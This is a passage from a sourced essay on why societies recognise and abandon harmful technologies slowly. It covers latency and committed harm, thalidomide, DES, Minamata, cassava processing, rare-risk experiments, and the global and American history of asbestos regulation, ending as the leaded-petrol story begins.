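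Most of the public learned of the danger later than the experts. Newspapers and television in Britain and the United States began covering the subject in 1964. In 1982 a large audience watched the British documentary *Alice, a Fight for Life*, about Alice Jefferson, who had mesothelioma at 47 after working for a few months in an asbestos factory. Knowledge varied even among people in the trade. Montague Murray's patient knew in 1899 that the carding room was the most dangerous place to work. Yet when Gee visited British asbestos plants in the 1980s as a union safety adviser, workers reassured him by pointing to the retired colleagues who still came to the annual pensioners' party.

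## What keeps a danger from being recognised

Asbestos workers found the pensioners' party reassuring because the colleagues who had already died were not there. Users of other technologies can make the same mistake. Harm is hard to recognise if it comes late, looks like ordinary illness or strikes rarely, or if the people who hold the evidence would lose by releasing it. The harm from asbestos had most of these features. The harm from thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, had few of them, and doctors traced the injuries to the drug about four years after it went on sale.

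### Inventions that work before anyone understands them

People rarely wait to understand why something works before they use it. In Bocconi University's *Is Technology our Enemy?*, Mokyr argues that many inventions have a "narrow epistemic base", meaning that they work before anyone knows how or why. Without knowing why a process works, people will struggle to predict its other effects, so unexpected ones are likely.

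One of Mokyr's examples is the Haber-Bosch process of 1912, which makes ammonia for fertiliser out of nitrogen from the air. By 2000 it accounted for half the nutrients that the world's crops supplied. No one suspected until long after its invention that careless use of nitrates would cause huge algal blooms and leave "dead zones" in coastal waters.

Ignorance of this kind explains why a harm comes as a surprise, but not why people take so long to notice it. People learned that fire burns without a theory of combustion. Mokyr thinks people have more often than not managed to fix harmful side effects by improving a technique or replacing it. But they can fix a side effect only once they have noticed it, and how soon they notice depends on the form the harm takes.

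### Latency and committed harm

Suppose yearly use of a product doubles every D years, and exposure to it causes harm exactly L years later. The harm that has appeared by today comes from exposure at least L years ago. Under steady doubling, cumulative exposure also doubles every D years, so it is now 2^(L/D) times the exposure whose harm has appeared.

If use of a technology doubles every 10 years and the harm takes 30 years to appear, the eventual deaths from past exposure will be 2^3, or 8, times the deaths counted so far. When doctors have counted 1,000 deaths, the eventual total will be 8,000, so 7,000 are still to come even if all use stops that day. If the authorities take another 10 years to act and use keeps growing at the same rate, the eventual total doubles to 16,000.

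A product whose use doubles every year and whose harm appears after three years has the same ratio, because 3/1 equals 30/10. How much use grows during the delay matters more than the number of years. The authorities also have less time to respond, because the eventual total now doubles with every year they wait.

The formula depends on steady growth, a fixed delay and the same harm from every unit of exposure. Real products depart from all three:

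- A product has a launch date. With the 30-year delay and 10-year doubling, no harm at all appears for the first 30 years. The ratio is 15 after 40 years and 9 after 60, and only then settles towards 8.
- Use may level off. If it is constant from the start, as with the invented fireproof material, the ratio after 60 years is only 2.
- Some people fall ill sooner than others. If half the harm takes 20 years and half takes 40, the average delay is still 30 years, but the ratio falls from 8 to 6.4. The early cases also give doctors something to investigate.

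Asbestos gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. World use grew about fivefold in the 30 years to the early 1960s, doubling about every 13 years. At that rate, use would grow about 8.5-fold during the 40-year delay for mesothelioma, and 3- to 4-fold during the 20 to 25 years for lung cancer. These figures assume that exposure rose in line with the tonnes of asbestos used, but some workplaces became much less dusty.

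The recognition premise is therefore ambiguous, because the number of deaths so far can be small when the committed harm is already large.

### Harm that looks like ordinary illness

A product's harm is harder to notice when the disease it causes is already common. Suppose a product causes 50 extra cases of a disease in a country each year. If the disease normally strikes five people a year, the rise to 55 will alarm the specialists who treat it. If it normally strikes 5,000, the rise to 5,050 is smaller than the variation of about 70 cases that chance alone typically produces. Researchers could still find the harm by comparing people who use the product with people who don't, but somebody has to suspect the product first.

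Thalidomide caused alarming injuries. The West German company Grünenthal began selling the drug as a sedative in 1957, and many women took it for nausea in early pregnancy. Some of their babies were born with missing or very short arms or legs, a condition so rare that most doctors had never seen a case. In November 1961 the Hamburg paediatrician Widukind Lenz told Grünenthal that he suspected thalidomide, and the company withdrew it in West Germany later that month. William McBride, an obstetrician in Australia, had independently come to suspect the drug.

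Women who took thalidomide during pregnancy gave birth less than nine months later, and they could often remember what they had taken. Even so, the drug is usually estimated to have injured about 10,000 children before doctors identified the cause. If it had caused miscarriages instead, doctors might have taken far longer to identify it, because more than one in ten known pregnancies end in miscarriage anyway.

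Even a distinctive injury may be recognised late. From the 1940s, doctors prescribed diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen, to prevent miscarriage. In 1971 Arthur Herbst and two colleagues in Boston investigated eight young women with vaginal cancer. Seven of their mothers had taken DES during the pregnancy, compared with none of the mothers of 32 women without the cancer. Eight patients were enough to identify the cause because vaginal cancer is extremely rare in young women, but these patients were between 15 and 22 years old, so nobody could have done the study in 1950.

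### Bitter cassava

People can also avoid a danger they have never recognised. In *The Secret of Our Success*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that customs often protect people who do not know what the customs are for. His main example is the preparation of cassava (discussed in the University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?*).

Cassava, or manioc, is a starchy root and a staple for more than 800 million people, according to *World Health Organization estimates of the global and regional disease burden*. Bitter varieties contain compounds that release cyanide. The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the liquid, starch and fibre. They boil the liquid into a drink, and leave the starch and fibre for two more days before baking them. The women spend about a quarter of their day on this work. Henrich reports no evidence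 of chronic cyanide poisoning among the peoples of the Americas who have relied on bitter cassava for thousands of years.

He argues that people copy many habits at once from those who seem healthy, successful or respected, because they can't tell which habits produced the success. Over generations, the useful habits spread even if nobody understands them or knows, for example, that cyanide causes disease.

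This process depends on people being able to see a habit's benefit or harm when they decide whom to copy. Henrich imagines a Tukanoan mother who drops the steps that seem unnecessary. Boiling removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate sickness, so the food seems fine, and she has more time for her children. Her family falls ill only years or decades later. In the meantime, her neighbours see a household that is doing well, and some may copy her. Imitating success would then spread the dangerous shortcut. Communities that kept the old method might eventually prove healthier, but that difference could take generations to affect what people copy.

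Henrich regards cassava's arrival in Africa as a test of his account. The Portuguese took the crop to West Africa in the early 17th century without the processing technique. In a passage quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019), Henrich says that cassava spread quickly because it is easy to plant and yields well in poor soil, and that chronic cyanide poisoning is still a serious problem hundreds of years later. Some communities hardly process the root, and effective local methods are spreading only slowly. *Selective signatures and high genome-wide diversity in traditional Brazilian manioc*, a genetics article, also suggests that the crop sometimes travelled without all the knowledge that goes with it.

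Maize has a similar history. Slate Star Codex describes how the ancient Mexicans soaked it in a solution of burnt seashells, which prevented a vitamin deficiency. Europeans and Americans skipped this step for about 400 years. Three million Americans became ill and up to 100,000 died, and scientists did not identify the vitamins involved until 1937.

The medical evidence on cassava supports only part of Henrich's account. The best-known disease cassava causes is konzo, which permanently stiffens and weakens the legs. Nzwalo and Cliff explain in *Konzo* (2011) that it follows several weeks of eating little but high-cyanide cassava, and usually develops in less than a week. This is much faster than the poisoning Henrich describes.

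People have misread the cause of konzo, even though a sudden paralysis after a few weeks of exposure should be easier to trace than a cancer after 40 years. Some in the Congo attributed it to sorcery. They thought it came from misusing a fetish, also called konzo, that hunters used with traps to weaken the legs of wild animals. Health workers elsewhere mistook cases for polio, and investigators of a 1981 outbreak in Mozambique first suspected a virus. Nzwalo and Cliff found 6,788 reported cases up to 2009, but cite unofficial reports of 100,000 cases in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2000.

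Differences in diet made the cause of konzo harder to recognise. The body needs sulphur from protein to neutralise cyanide, so konzo mainly affects people who eat cassava and little else. *Konzo prevention in six villages in the DRC* cites outbreaks in three countries where people of the same ethnic group living 5 km away had access to fish or game and almost no konzo. If both groups ate cassava, comparing them would have suggested that cassava was not the cause. Even now the role of cyanide is not fully settled, because most of the evidence comes from comparing whole communities and researchers have not established how the nerve damage occurs.

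Other effects of cassava fit Henrich's argument better. Tropical ataxic neuropathy, another nerve disease, develops after many years of eating cassava. *Children's cognitive impairment associated with cassava cyanide* describes impaired thinking in children who do not have konzo but live in areas where it occurs. Parents would find this impairment very hard to notice if most children in the village had it.

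Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, doubt that the Tukanoans follow their method on faith. They point out that the laborious early steps have an obvious purpose, because they remove the bitterness and prevent immediate sickness. The last step takes time but little effort. Darna Dufour, who did most of the original research, told them that people like the sourdough taste and better texture that the wait gives the bread. Mercier and Morin accept that the Tukanoans may have acquired this taste because they were already making bread that way. To test this, they suggest offering bread made with and without the wait to people from other cultures.

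A reader's comment on Benquo's *Reason isn't magic* (2019), a forum post, also objects that cassava poisoning can cause vomiting and dizziness within four to six hours, which farmers could hardly miss. This is a good objection to the view that the danger of raw cassava is hidden, but Henrich is writing about boiled cassava, which no longer causes these early symptoms. The same reader wonders whether Amazonian peoples have evolved a greater resistance to cyanide, but admits that this is conjecture.

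The physician Hans Rosling's account of the 1981 outbreak in Mozambique, quoted in a comment on Mercier and Morin's essay, is a bigger problem for Henrich. Everyone in the area knew that cassava needed three days of processing. But the harvest had been terrible, and the government was paying record prices for processed cassava. Poor farmers sold all they had, came home hungry and ate roots straight from the field. Nzwalo and Cliff likewise attribute poor processing in konzo areas to people taking shortcuts in established methods when food is scarce. Drought can also raise the cyanide in the roots beyond what the usual methods can remove.

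These farmers still knew the technique, but according to Rosling, none of them had heard of anyone being poisoned, because the technique had always worked. That may have made the rule easier to break when they were hungry, so both ignorance and poverty seem to have contributed.

Adopting cassava was not necessarily a mistake either. It survives droughts that destroy other crops, and badly processed cassava may be the safer choice for someone who would otherwise starve. The processing shortcut is a clearer candidate for net harm when people have enough food and time to process the root properly.

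### Harm that is rare but severe

A danger can go unrecognised because it seldom causes harm, even if the harm is immediate and unmistakable when it occurs. A factory with a 1 per cent chance of a disaster each year has about a 74 per cent chance of running for 30 years without one, so most people who live near such a factory for that long will have experienced it only as safe.

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) tested how people respond to rare outcomes when they have to learn about them for themselves. They had 100 students at the Technion in Israel choose between pairs of options for real money. Half the students read a description of the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to sample its outcomes before making a choice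 that counted. Each student did three of the six choice problems, so 25 students in each group did each problem.

In one problem, the students could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10 per cent chance of losing 32. The gamble is slightly worse on average, with an expected loss of 3.2 points. Among students who read the odds, 64 per cent chose the certain loss, compared with 28 per cent of those who learned by sampling. Rare gains showed the same pattern. In a choice between a 2.5 per cent chance of winning 32 points and a 25 per cent chance of winning 3, the larger prize attracted 64 per cent of the students who read the odds but 12 per cent of those who sampled.

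Across the six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points. Five of the differences were statistically significant, and all six were in the direction Hertwig and colleagues would expect if people who learn from experience give rare outcomes too little weight.

Part of the explanation is that the students stopped sampling early. They typically pressed the buttons 15 times, about seven times per button. Seven presses have a 48 per cent chance of missing an outcome that comes up one time in ten. Of the 25 students who sampled the gamble with the large loss, 12 saw the loss less often than its true probability. All 12 took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13.

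Recent results also influenced the students' choices more than early ones. The second half of a student's samples predicted 75 per cent of the final choices, and the first half 59 per cent. Relying on recent results favours common outcomes, because a rare one is unlikely to have happened recently.

Psychologists disagree about how much small samples explain. Fox and Hadar (2006) attributed the difference between the groups to sampling error. In their view, a student who never saw the large loss may have weighed the available evidence well. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that sampling error is only part of the explanation. Experiments in which people know the odds from the start also suggest this. People who choose repeatedly between a certain loss of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20 tend to prefer the certain loss at first,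 but they come to prefer the gamble after seeing the results of fewer than five rounds.

If small samples are the only reason people fail to recognise a rare danger, pooling records should solve the problem. A register of 10,000 factories, each with a 1 per cent annual risk of disaster, would record about 100 disasters a year, although most neighbours would never see one. If people also discount rare dangers they know about, some will carry on as before even after reading the register.

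A laboratory game is limited evidence about this, because the students were playing for 2 cents a point and someone who risks death may sample and choose differently. People also rely on more than their own experience. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of a childhood vaccine after which about one child in 14,000 has a seizure. Parents who read that figure may give the risk too much weight, while a doctor who has vaccinated hundreds of children without seeing a seizure may give it too little. A published warning can therefore lead people to refuse something that would benefit them.

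### Evidence in the hands of interested parties

The people who profit from a product are often the best placed to detect its harms. A manufacturer knows what the product contains, employs the most heavily exposed workers and receives the complaints. Mokyr notes that those who cause harm to others have no incentive to pay for a remedy. They have even less reason to pay for research that would reveal the harm. The asbestos firms that withheld evidence from animal experiments and human cases had it because they had paid for the experiments or employed the patients.

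The European Environment Agency's second volume on missed warnings includes the poisoning at Minamata in Japan, which also involved secret evidence. The chemical company Chisso released waste containing methylmercury, which built up in the bay's fish and shellfish. People who ate them developed numbness, lost control of their movements and in severe cases died. Hajime Hosokawa, the director of the company's hospital, reported the outbreak to the health authorities in 1956.

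Researchers at Kumamoto University suspected manganese, selenium and thallium before they concluded in 1959 that organic mercury caused Minamata disease. Later that year Hosokawa fed factory waste to a cat, which developed the disease. The company kept the result secret and stopped him from continuing. Until 1968 it used the process that produced the mercury waste. The disease was unusual enough for doctors to notice quickly, and its symptoms did not take decades to appear. The dispute was over its source, about which the company had some of the best evidence.

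The Guardian's *Europe 'has failed to learn from environmental disasters'* (2013) reports that the second volume's contributors accuse industry of working to corrupt or undermine regulation. UN-SPIDER's *Early Warning*, a United Nations notice about the same volume, refers to warning signs that were "suppressed or ignored". Of the two, only suppression clearly keeps a danger from being recognised, because officials may ignore a warning they believe.

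### From first warning to restriction

According to *Twelve late lessons*, the European Environment Agency asked all the contributors to its first volume when the first credible scientific warning came, and what regulators and others then did or failed to do. The table applies these questions to three hazards from the two volumes, with thalidomide for comparison.

| Hazard | Use began | First warning | Restriction or end of use | Years from use to warning | Years from warning to restriction |
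|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos dust, Britain | about 1879 | 1898 | 1931 | 19 | 33 |
| Mercury waste, Minamata | 1932 | 1956 | 1968 | 24 | 12 |
| DES in pregnancy, United States | 1940s | 1971 | 1971 | about 25 | less than 1 |
| Thalidomide, West Germany | 1957 | 1961 | 1961 | 4 | less than 1 |

These gaps depend a lot on what counts as a warning. The table dates the DES warning to the study of vaginal cancer, after which American regulators told doctors within months not to prescribe the drug in pregnancy. But Antoine Lacassagne had reported in 1938 that DES caused breast tumours in mice. If his report counts as the warning, it came before the drug was used in pregnancy, and the authorities took 33 years to act. His result was a reason for caution, but it concerned a different cancer in a different species, and nobody in 1938 could have inferred from it what would happen to the daughters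 of women who took the drug.

The date of a restriction can also mislead. At Minamata, Chisso stopped using the process in 1968 because it had become obsolete. The government formally accepted the cause of the disease a few months later, so official recognition did not cause Chisso to stop.

The time from first use to first warning mostly reflects how long the harm took to appear and how easy it was to identify. The time from warning to restriction is harder to interpret from dates alone, because it includes both the years before officials were convinced and any years when they were convinced but did not act. In the British asbestos case, nearly all of the 33 years from warning to restriction passed before the government accepted the evidence.

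The cases are also weak evidence of how often people miss warnings. The European Environment Agency says that clear evidence of a hazard was often ignored in the 14 cases in its first volume, and *Late lessons from early warnings* says that cases were chosen partly to interest readers on both sides of the Atlantic. A collection chosen this way will contain few warnings that people heeded promptly, and few that proved mistaken. To estimate the usual delay, researchers would have to take every credible warning from a given period and trace what happened after each one.

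## Why asbestos use continued after the danger was known

World production of asbestos rose by 73 per cent in the 13 years after most experts accepted that it causes mesothelioma. According to the reversal premise, people stop using a technology in time once they recognise its harm. The world as a whole did not do this with asbestos, although use in some countries fell steeply from the 1970s.

### Production before and after 1964

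The figures up to 1980 in this table come from *Worldwide Asbestos Supply and Consumption Trends from 1900 through 2003* (Virta, 2006). The 2025 figures are estimates by the U.S. Geological Survey (2026), which also published Virta's work.

| Year | World production (tonnes) | United States consumption (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2,214,000 | 643,000 |
| 1964 | 2,768,000 | 738,000 |
| 1970 | 3,494,000 | 665,000 |
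| 1977 (world peak) | 4,793,000 | 610,000 |
| 1980 | 4,699,000 | 356,000 |
| 2025 | 960,000 | 50 |

Virta puts total world production from 1900 to 2003 at about 181 million tonnes. His yearly figures up to 1964 add up to about 45 million, so roughly three-quarters of the asbestos was mined after 1964, by which time experts had accepted the full cancer danger.

World production in 2025 was a fifth of the peak. Russia mined about 310,000 tonnes, China and Kazakhstan 250,000 each, and Brazil 150,000. The Russian figure is doubtful. The U.S. Geological Survey (2025) put Russia's 2024 output at 600,000 tonnes but has since cut that estimate to about 307,000. *A Peek behind Russia's Asbestos Curtain* (2026), published by IBAS, which campaigns for a worldwide ban, quotes a statement that newer data show Russia producing at typical levels. If Russia still mines 600,000 tonnes, the world total is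 about 1.25 million.

Most asbestos now goes into cement pipes, roofing sheets and other building materials in Asia. India, which mines almost none of its own, is the largest importer.

Brazil, one of the four producers, still exports asbestos even though its Supreme Court has recognised the danger. The court ruled in 2017 that mining, selling and using asbestos were unconstitutional, and upheld the ruling in 2023. In 2024 the state of Goiás, which has the country's only working mine, gave the mine's owner five years to stop. But the five years start only when the owner and the state agree a plan for closing the mine, and they had not done so by September 2025.

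### What slowed the change

Asbestos was hard to replace because it had about 3,000 uses by 1958, and no single material could serve them all. According to Virta, large-scale mining of wollastonite, a mineral that now replaces asbestos in some products, began only in the 1950s, and aramid, a fire-resistant fibre for textiles, reached the market in the 1970s. Cast-iron water pipes corroded in the alkaline soils of the American south-west, and plastic pipes came later. After the Second World War, researchers made a large effort to synthesise asbestos or find substitutes because governments worried about wartime supply, but substitutes took another 20 years to start gaining market share.

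This is a fair explanation for slow change in the 1960s, but a poor one for continued use today. Asbestos cement's share of world asbestos consumption rose from about 66 per cent in 1980 to more than 85 per cent in 2003. Manufacturers in many countries now make similar sheets and pipes without asbestos. Asbestos cement is still used mainly because it is cheap and durable, and because factories can make it with simple equipment and little capital.

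Asbestos already in buildings also prolongs exposure. Builders sprayed it on steel girders, wrapped it round boilers and mixed it into floor tiles, plaster and roofing. A ban on sales leaves it in place, and electricians, plumbers and demolition workers may disturb it decades later. Removing it also raises dust, so owners often seal it and leave it there. In *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (2026), Gelman, an American lawyer who represents injured workers, notes that the latest American ban does nothing for people already exposed and does not regulate the old material.

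Asbestos mostly killed different people from those who gained from it. A family with an asbestos-cement roof got cheap shelter at little risk to itself, while the workers who mined the asbestos, made the sheets and sawed them breathed the dust. As long as sick workers bore the cost of their own illness, makers and buyers had little financial reason to change.

In the United States, lawsuits moved part of that cost to the manufacturers. Gelman traces modern asbestos litigation to *Borel v. Fibreboard*, a case brought by an insulation worker and decided in 1973. American consumption peaked that year at 803,000 tonnes and had fallen 93 per cent, to 55,000, by 1989. Virta says liability contributed to the shift to other materials and helped drive many firms into bankruptcy. It is hard to say how much of the fall was due to the lawsuits, because in the same years the government tightened its limits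 on dust, the public grew alarmed and substitutes improved. Consumption also fell in Western Europe, where injured workers relied less on lawsuits.

### The argument over chrysotile

Producers also argue that people can use chrysotile, or white asbestos, safely if they control the dust. The argument matters because chrysotile is the only type industry has used in significant amounts this century.

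Some evidence supports treating chrysotile, or white asbestos, differently. Its fibres break down faster in the lungs than those of blue and brown asbestos. In 2000 the British statisticians John Hodgson and Andrew Darnton compared studies of exposed workers and estimated that, for the same exposure, brown asbestos carries about 100 times the mesothelioma risk of white, and blue about 500 times. For lung cancer they found a smaller and less certain difference of 10 to 50 times.

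Chrysotile's risk is lower but still real, and counting only mesotheliomas misses most of the cancers it causes. In 2012 Valerie McCormack and colleagues pooled studies of 55 groups of asbestos workers. Among those who had worked with chrysotile, they found about six deaths from asbestos-related lung cancer for each death from mesothelioma, compared with fewer than one among those who had worked with blue asbestos. The International Agency for Research on Cancer classifies every type of asbestos as a cause of cancer in humans.

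The argument for controlled use also depends on the controls. A factory can enclose its machines and measure its air, but most of its sheets end up on building sites, where people cut, drill and eventually break them, often without masks or any idea what the sheets contain. Britain's 1931 regulations had the same gap, since they left out insulation workers. Controlled use is most believable in a plant with a few trained workers and a closed process, but most asbestos now goes into cheap roofing, where it is least believable.

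The dispute over chrysotile has also kept it off the main list of the Rotterdam Convention, a treaty on trade in hazardous chemicals. Exporters may ship a listed substance only to countries whose governments have agreed to receive it. The treaty's scientific committee has recommended listing chrysotile, and the other commercial types of asbestos are already on the list. But member countries add substances by consensus, so one objection is enough to block a listing. Russia, Kazakhstan and a changing group of other countries objected at every conference from 2006 to 2025.

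The deadlock probably explains little of the continued use. A listing would give importing governments information and a formal chance to refuse imports, but they can already refuse them, and about 70 countries have banned asbestos without waiting for the treaty.

### The American ban

On 12 July 1989, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule to ban most asbestos products in stages, according to EPA's *Asbestos Ban and Phase-Out Federal Register Notices*. EPA expected the ban to prevent 202 cancer deaths, or 148 after discounting (giving less weight to benefits that come later). It estimated the cost at about $450 million to $800 million, depending on the price of substitutes, or roughly $2 million to $5 million per life saved.

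These are small numbers of lives for such a dangerous material because EPA counted only the deaths it could quantify from about 13 years of future use, and Americans had already cut most of their asbestos use by then. The ban could not prevent deaths from earlier exposure.

Manufacturers challenged the rule before the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the judges did not dispute that asbestos causes cancer, but they objected to how EPA had chosen its remedy. EPA was acting under the Toxic Substances Control Act, which required it to choose the least burdensome rule that would give adequate protection. It had compared a near-total ban with doing nothing, without working out the costs and benefits of intermediate steps such as warning labels or stricter dust limits.

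The judges also looked at products one by one. Banning asbestos-cement pipe would have saved three lives at a cost of $43 million to $76 million each, far more than the average for the whole rule. The case for a ban was strongest for brakes, which accounted for 102 of the 148 discounted lives the rule was expected to save, but EPA had not properly studied whether cars with other brake linings would have more accidents. The court wanted EPA to weigh the dangers of the replacements against those of asbestos.

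The demand that EPA consider the risks of substitutes was sound in principle, since a ban that prevents cancers but causes car crashes may save no lives overall. The difficulty was that EPA had to supply the proof. It had already spent ten years on the rule, and the court now expected it to compare several remedies, and the risks of the likely substitutes, for each of many products. The judges struck down most of the ban, leaving in force a prohibition on new uses and on a few products already off the market.

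The ruling prolonged American asbestos use for decades, but at a low level, so it did less harm than the delay in the 1960s and 1970s. By Virta's figures, the country consumed about 12 million tonnes from 1965 to 1991 and only about 230,000 tonnes from 1992 to 2003, not counting asbestos in imported goods. Even if the 1989 ban had ended all use at once, it would have prevented less than 5 per cent of American asbestos use after 1964.

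The ruling may have weakened the control of other chemicals even more. Rothschild (2024), a legal scholar, writes that people long considered the Toxic Substances Control Act a "dead letter" after EPA lost the case. The agency stopped trying to use the act to ban chemicals until Congress amended it in 2016. The amended act no longer requires EPA to choose the least burdensome rule, and EPA must now decide whether a risk is unreasonable without considering the cost of removing it.

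Under the amended law, EPA (2024) banned the remaining uses of chrysotile that it had found to pose an unreasonable risk, mainly brakes, gaskets and the diaphragms that some chlorine plants use. Imports of raw fibre had to stop in May 2024. Most of the chlorine plants have until 2029 to change over and the rest until 2036, while gaskets for disposing of nuclear material may stay in use until the end of 2037. Americans had used only about 150 tonnes of raw fibre in 2023, so most of the market had disappeared before the ban.

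In 2025 EPA, under a new administration, asked the court to pause the lawsuits against its chrysotile asbestos rule so that it could consider changing the rule. The agency dropped that plan in July and let the case go ahead, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Backs Off Plan to Revamp Chrysotile Asbestos Phase Out Rule* (2025). Olin, one of the few American companies that had used asbestos to make chlorine, withdrew its lawsuit against the rule in May 2026. It had also asked EPA for two more years to comply, according to Bloomberg Law's *Olin Drops Lawsuit Opposing EPA's Chrysotile Asbestos Rule*.

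In the same month, the American Chemistry Council (2026) and allied trade groups told the court that they no longer wanted it to throw out EPA's evaluation of the risk from chrysotile, although they continued to fight parts of the ban. Dropping that challenge did not mean they accepted the evaluation, but their remaining dispute was over what the government should do about chrysotile.

The Fifth Circuit dismissed all the challenges on 19 November 2026. Judge Engelhardt (2026) wrote in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* that none of the challengers had shown standing, meaning a concrete injury that entitled them to sue. The challengers included trade groups, which thought the ban went too far, and a union and several health organisations, which thought it too weak. The chrysotile rule therefore remains in force, but no court has decided whether it is lawful.

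The asbestos rule may still be vulnerable. In September 2026 a different panel of the same court struck down EPA's rule on methylene chloride, a solvent, because of how the agency had assessed the risk. National Law Review's *TSCA Upheaval* compares the ruling's possible effect on EPA with that of the 1991 decision. EPA could also extend the asbestos rule's deadlines or reopen the rule.

### What an early ban achieved

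Sweden acted sooner, severely restricting asbestos in the mid-1970s, when world production was still rising. Swedish use fell within a few years, and a general ban followed in 1982.

In 2015, Bengt Järvholm and Alex Burdorf used Sweden's cancer register to look for the effect of the restrictions. They compared people who had reached working age before the restrictions with those who mostly started work afterwards. After allowing for age, men born between 1955 and 1979 had developed pleural mesothelioma at about a sixth of the rate of men born in the 1940s. Among women, who had seldom worked with asbestos, the later group's rate was about half that of the earlier group. Järvholm and Burdorf estimated that by 2012 the restrictions were preventing about ten cases a year in people under 57.

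Ten cases a year is small, but the number should grow as these generations reach the ages when mesothelioma is most common. Sweden's total number of cases stayed high for decades because older men had breathed the dust before the restrictions. A government that judged the policy after ten or even twenty years would have seen almost no benefit.

The Swedish figures show that a rich country could stop using asbestos in the 1970s, and that people who started work afterwards were much safer. They cannot separate the effect of the legal ban from that of the earlier fall in use.

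### How many people asbestos kills

The most widely cited estimates of asbestos deaths come from the Global Burden of Disease study, an international project that attributes deaths to their causes. Its recent editions put deaths from workplace exposure at more than 200,000 a year, a figure the World Health Organization also uses.

Nobody can count these deaths directly. Mesothelioma, which doctors can usually attribute to asbestos, causes fewer than 30,000 of them. Most of the others are lung cancers, whose cause is harder to establish. To estimate their number, the researchers use a country's mesothelioma rate as a measure of how much asbestos its people breathed in the past. They compare it with the rate in a heavily exposed group, then apply the lung cancer risk from studies of asbestos workers.

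The method is reasonable, but it has two weaknesses. Many poorer countries diagnose few of their mesotheliomas, so the estimate for them may be too low. McCormack and colleagues also found that the number of lung cancers per mesothelioma varies with the type of asbestos.

Estimates of the American death toll from asbestos depend heavily on the assumed ratio of lung cancers to mesotheliomas. American death certificates record about 2,500 deaths from mesothelioma a year. With McCormack's ratio of 1.9 lung cancers per mesothelioma for workers exposed to a mixture of asbestos types, the two cancers together would kill about 7,000 people a year. With her ratio of 6.1 for chrysotile, they would kill about 18,000. Asbestosis and rarer cancers would add to both figures, but probably not enough to reach the estimate of 40,000 a year that the National Law Review repeats without explaining how it was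 calculated. The annual toll is certainly in the thousands and probably above 10,000.

Because of the long latency, today's deaths come largely from asbestos used in the 1970s and 1980s, when the world produced 4 to 5 million tonnes a year. That is very roughly one death for every 20 tonnes. At the same ratio, the 930,000 tonnes used worldwide in 2025 would eventually kill about 46,000 people. The true number could be much lower, because industry has stopped using the blue and brown types and some factories control dust better. It could also be higher if poor countries are now failing to record many cases.

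### Did asbestos save more lives than it took?

Asbestos also saved lives. It slowed fires in theatres, ships and offices, protected people who worked near boilers, and kept brakes from failing when hot. Virta argues that without many asbestos products "health and safety could have been jeopardized", but he gives no number of lives saved. Nobody appears to have measured these benefits for the world or for any one country, so any judgement about whether they outweighed the harm depends on rough reasoning.

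If nothing had replaced asbestos, the amount used each year around 1980 would have had to save about 200,000 lives to offset the deaths it caused. Burns of every kind now kill about 180,000 people a year, according to the World Health Organization. Fireproofing alone would therefore have had to prevent more deaths than all burns cause today. That is hard to believe, because two-thirds of the asbestos went into cement products that builders often chose for their price.

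Water pipes are a stronger candidate for a use of asbestos that saved lives. Clean piped water prevents many deaths from infection, and after 1929 manufacturers could mass-produce cheap pipes from asbestos cement. If even a small share of the towns that laid them would otherwise have gone without piped water, the pipes may have saved many lives. But most towns could have used iron, steel or concrete, perhaps later or at greater expense. Overall, asbestos probably caused more deaths than it prevented, even compared with using nothing in its place, though this is a judgement rather than a measurement.

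By the late 1970s, builders and manufacturers in rich countries could buy substitutes that worked nearly as well for most uses, so asbestos saved few extra lives to set against the cancers it caused. Some caution is warranted because Virta points out that nobody knows the long-term risks of many substitutes, and the judges of 1991 were right that a worse brake can kill. But countries such as Sweden have done without asbestos for more than 40 years, and no comparable epidemic has appeared among people who work with its replacements.

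Asbestos as it was used also did much more harm than controlled use would have done. Exhaust fans, enclosed machines and wetting the material would have greatly reduced the dust workers breathed while keeping nearly all of the fire protection. Inspectors were asking for some of these measures before the First World War. It is less certain that controls would have been enough, because nobody has shown that they work for building products that millions of people handle.

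The benefit and the harm also fell on different people. However much asbestos improved public safety, the New York insulation workers whom Selikoff followed were worse off because of it.

The harm to whole societies was proportionally much smaller. About 60 million people die worldwide each year, so asbestos accounts for roughly one death in 300. Populations and economies kept growing in the countries that used the most asbestos, and it never threatened the existence of any society. Those countries could therefore be slow to stop using it. Many eventually did stop, but only after using most of the asbestos they would ever use.

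## Why people adopt technologies they know to be harmful

People may adopt a technology they know or strongly suspect to be dangerous because the harm falls mainly on others, as it did on asbestos workers, or because a rival could gain a dangerous advantage by adopting it first. In both cases the control premise fails, because the people in danger cannot safely refuse. People may also decide that the gain is worth the risk, even to themselves. The benefit premise then holds, even if the technology shortens their lives.

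### Leaded petrol

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that a little tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, which happens when part of the fuel explodes at the wrong moment. Engines could then run at higher compression and get more power from each gallon. Alcohol also prevented knocking, but engines needed much more of it, and General Motors could not patent it. American motorists could buy leaded petrol from 1923.

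In October 1924, workers who made the additive at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey became violently ill. Five died, and 80 per cent of those affected had convulsions, according to *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, a review article. Workers also died at two other plants. New York City and several other places banned the fuel, and in May 1925 its makers suspended sales while the US Surgeon General, who headed the Public Health Service, held a conference.

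A month earlier the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson had told a meeting of safety engineers that lead poisoning would develop very gradually. He predicted that leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use before the public and the government awakens to the situation", as *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* recounts. Industry speakers at the conference replied that the fuel was vital to the economy and that factories could protect their workers. They wanted the critics to prove that the public was in danger. The conference lasted one day and left the question to a committee of seven experts.

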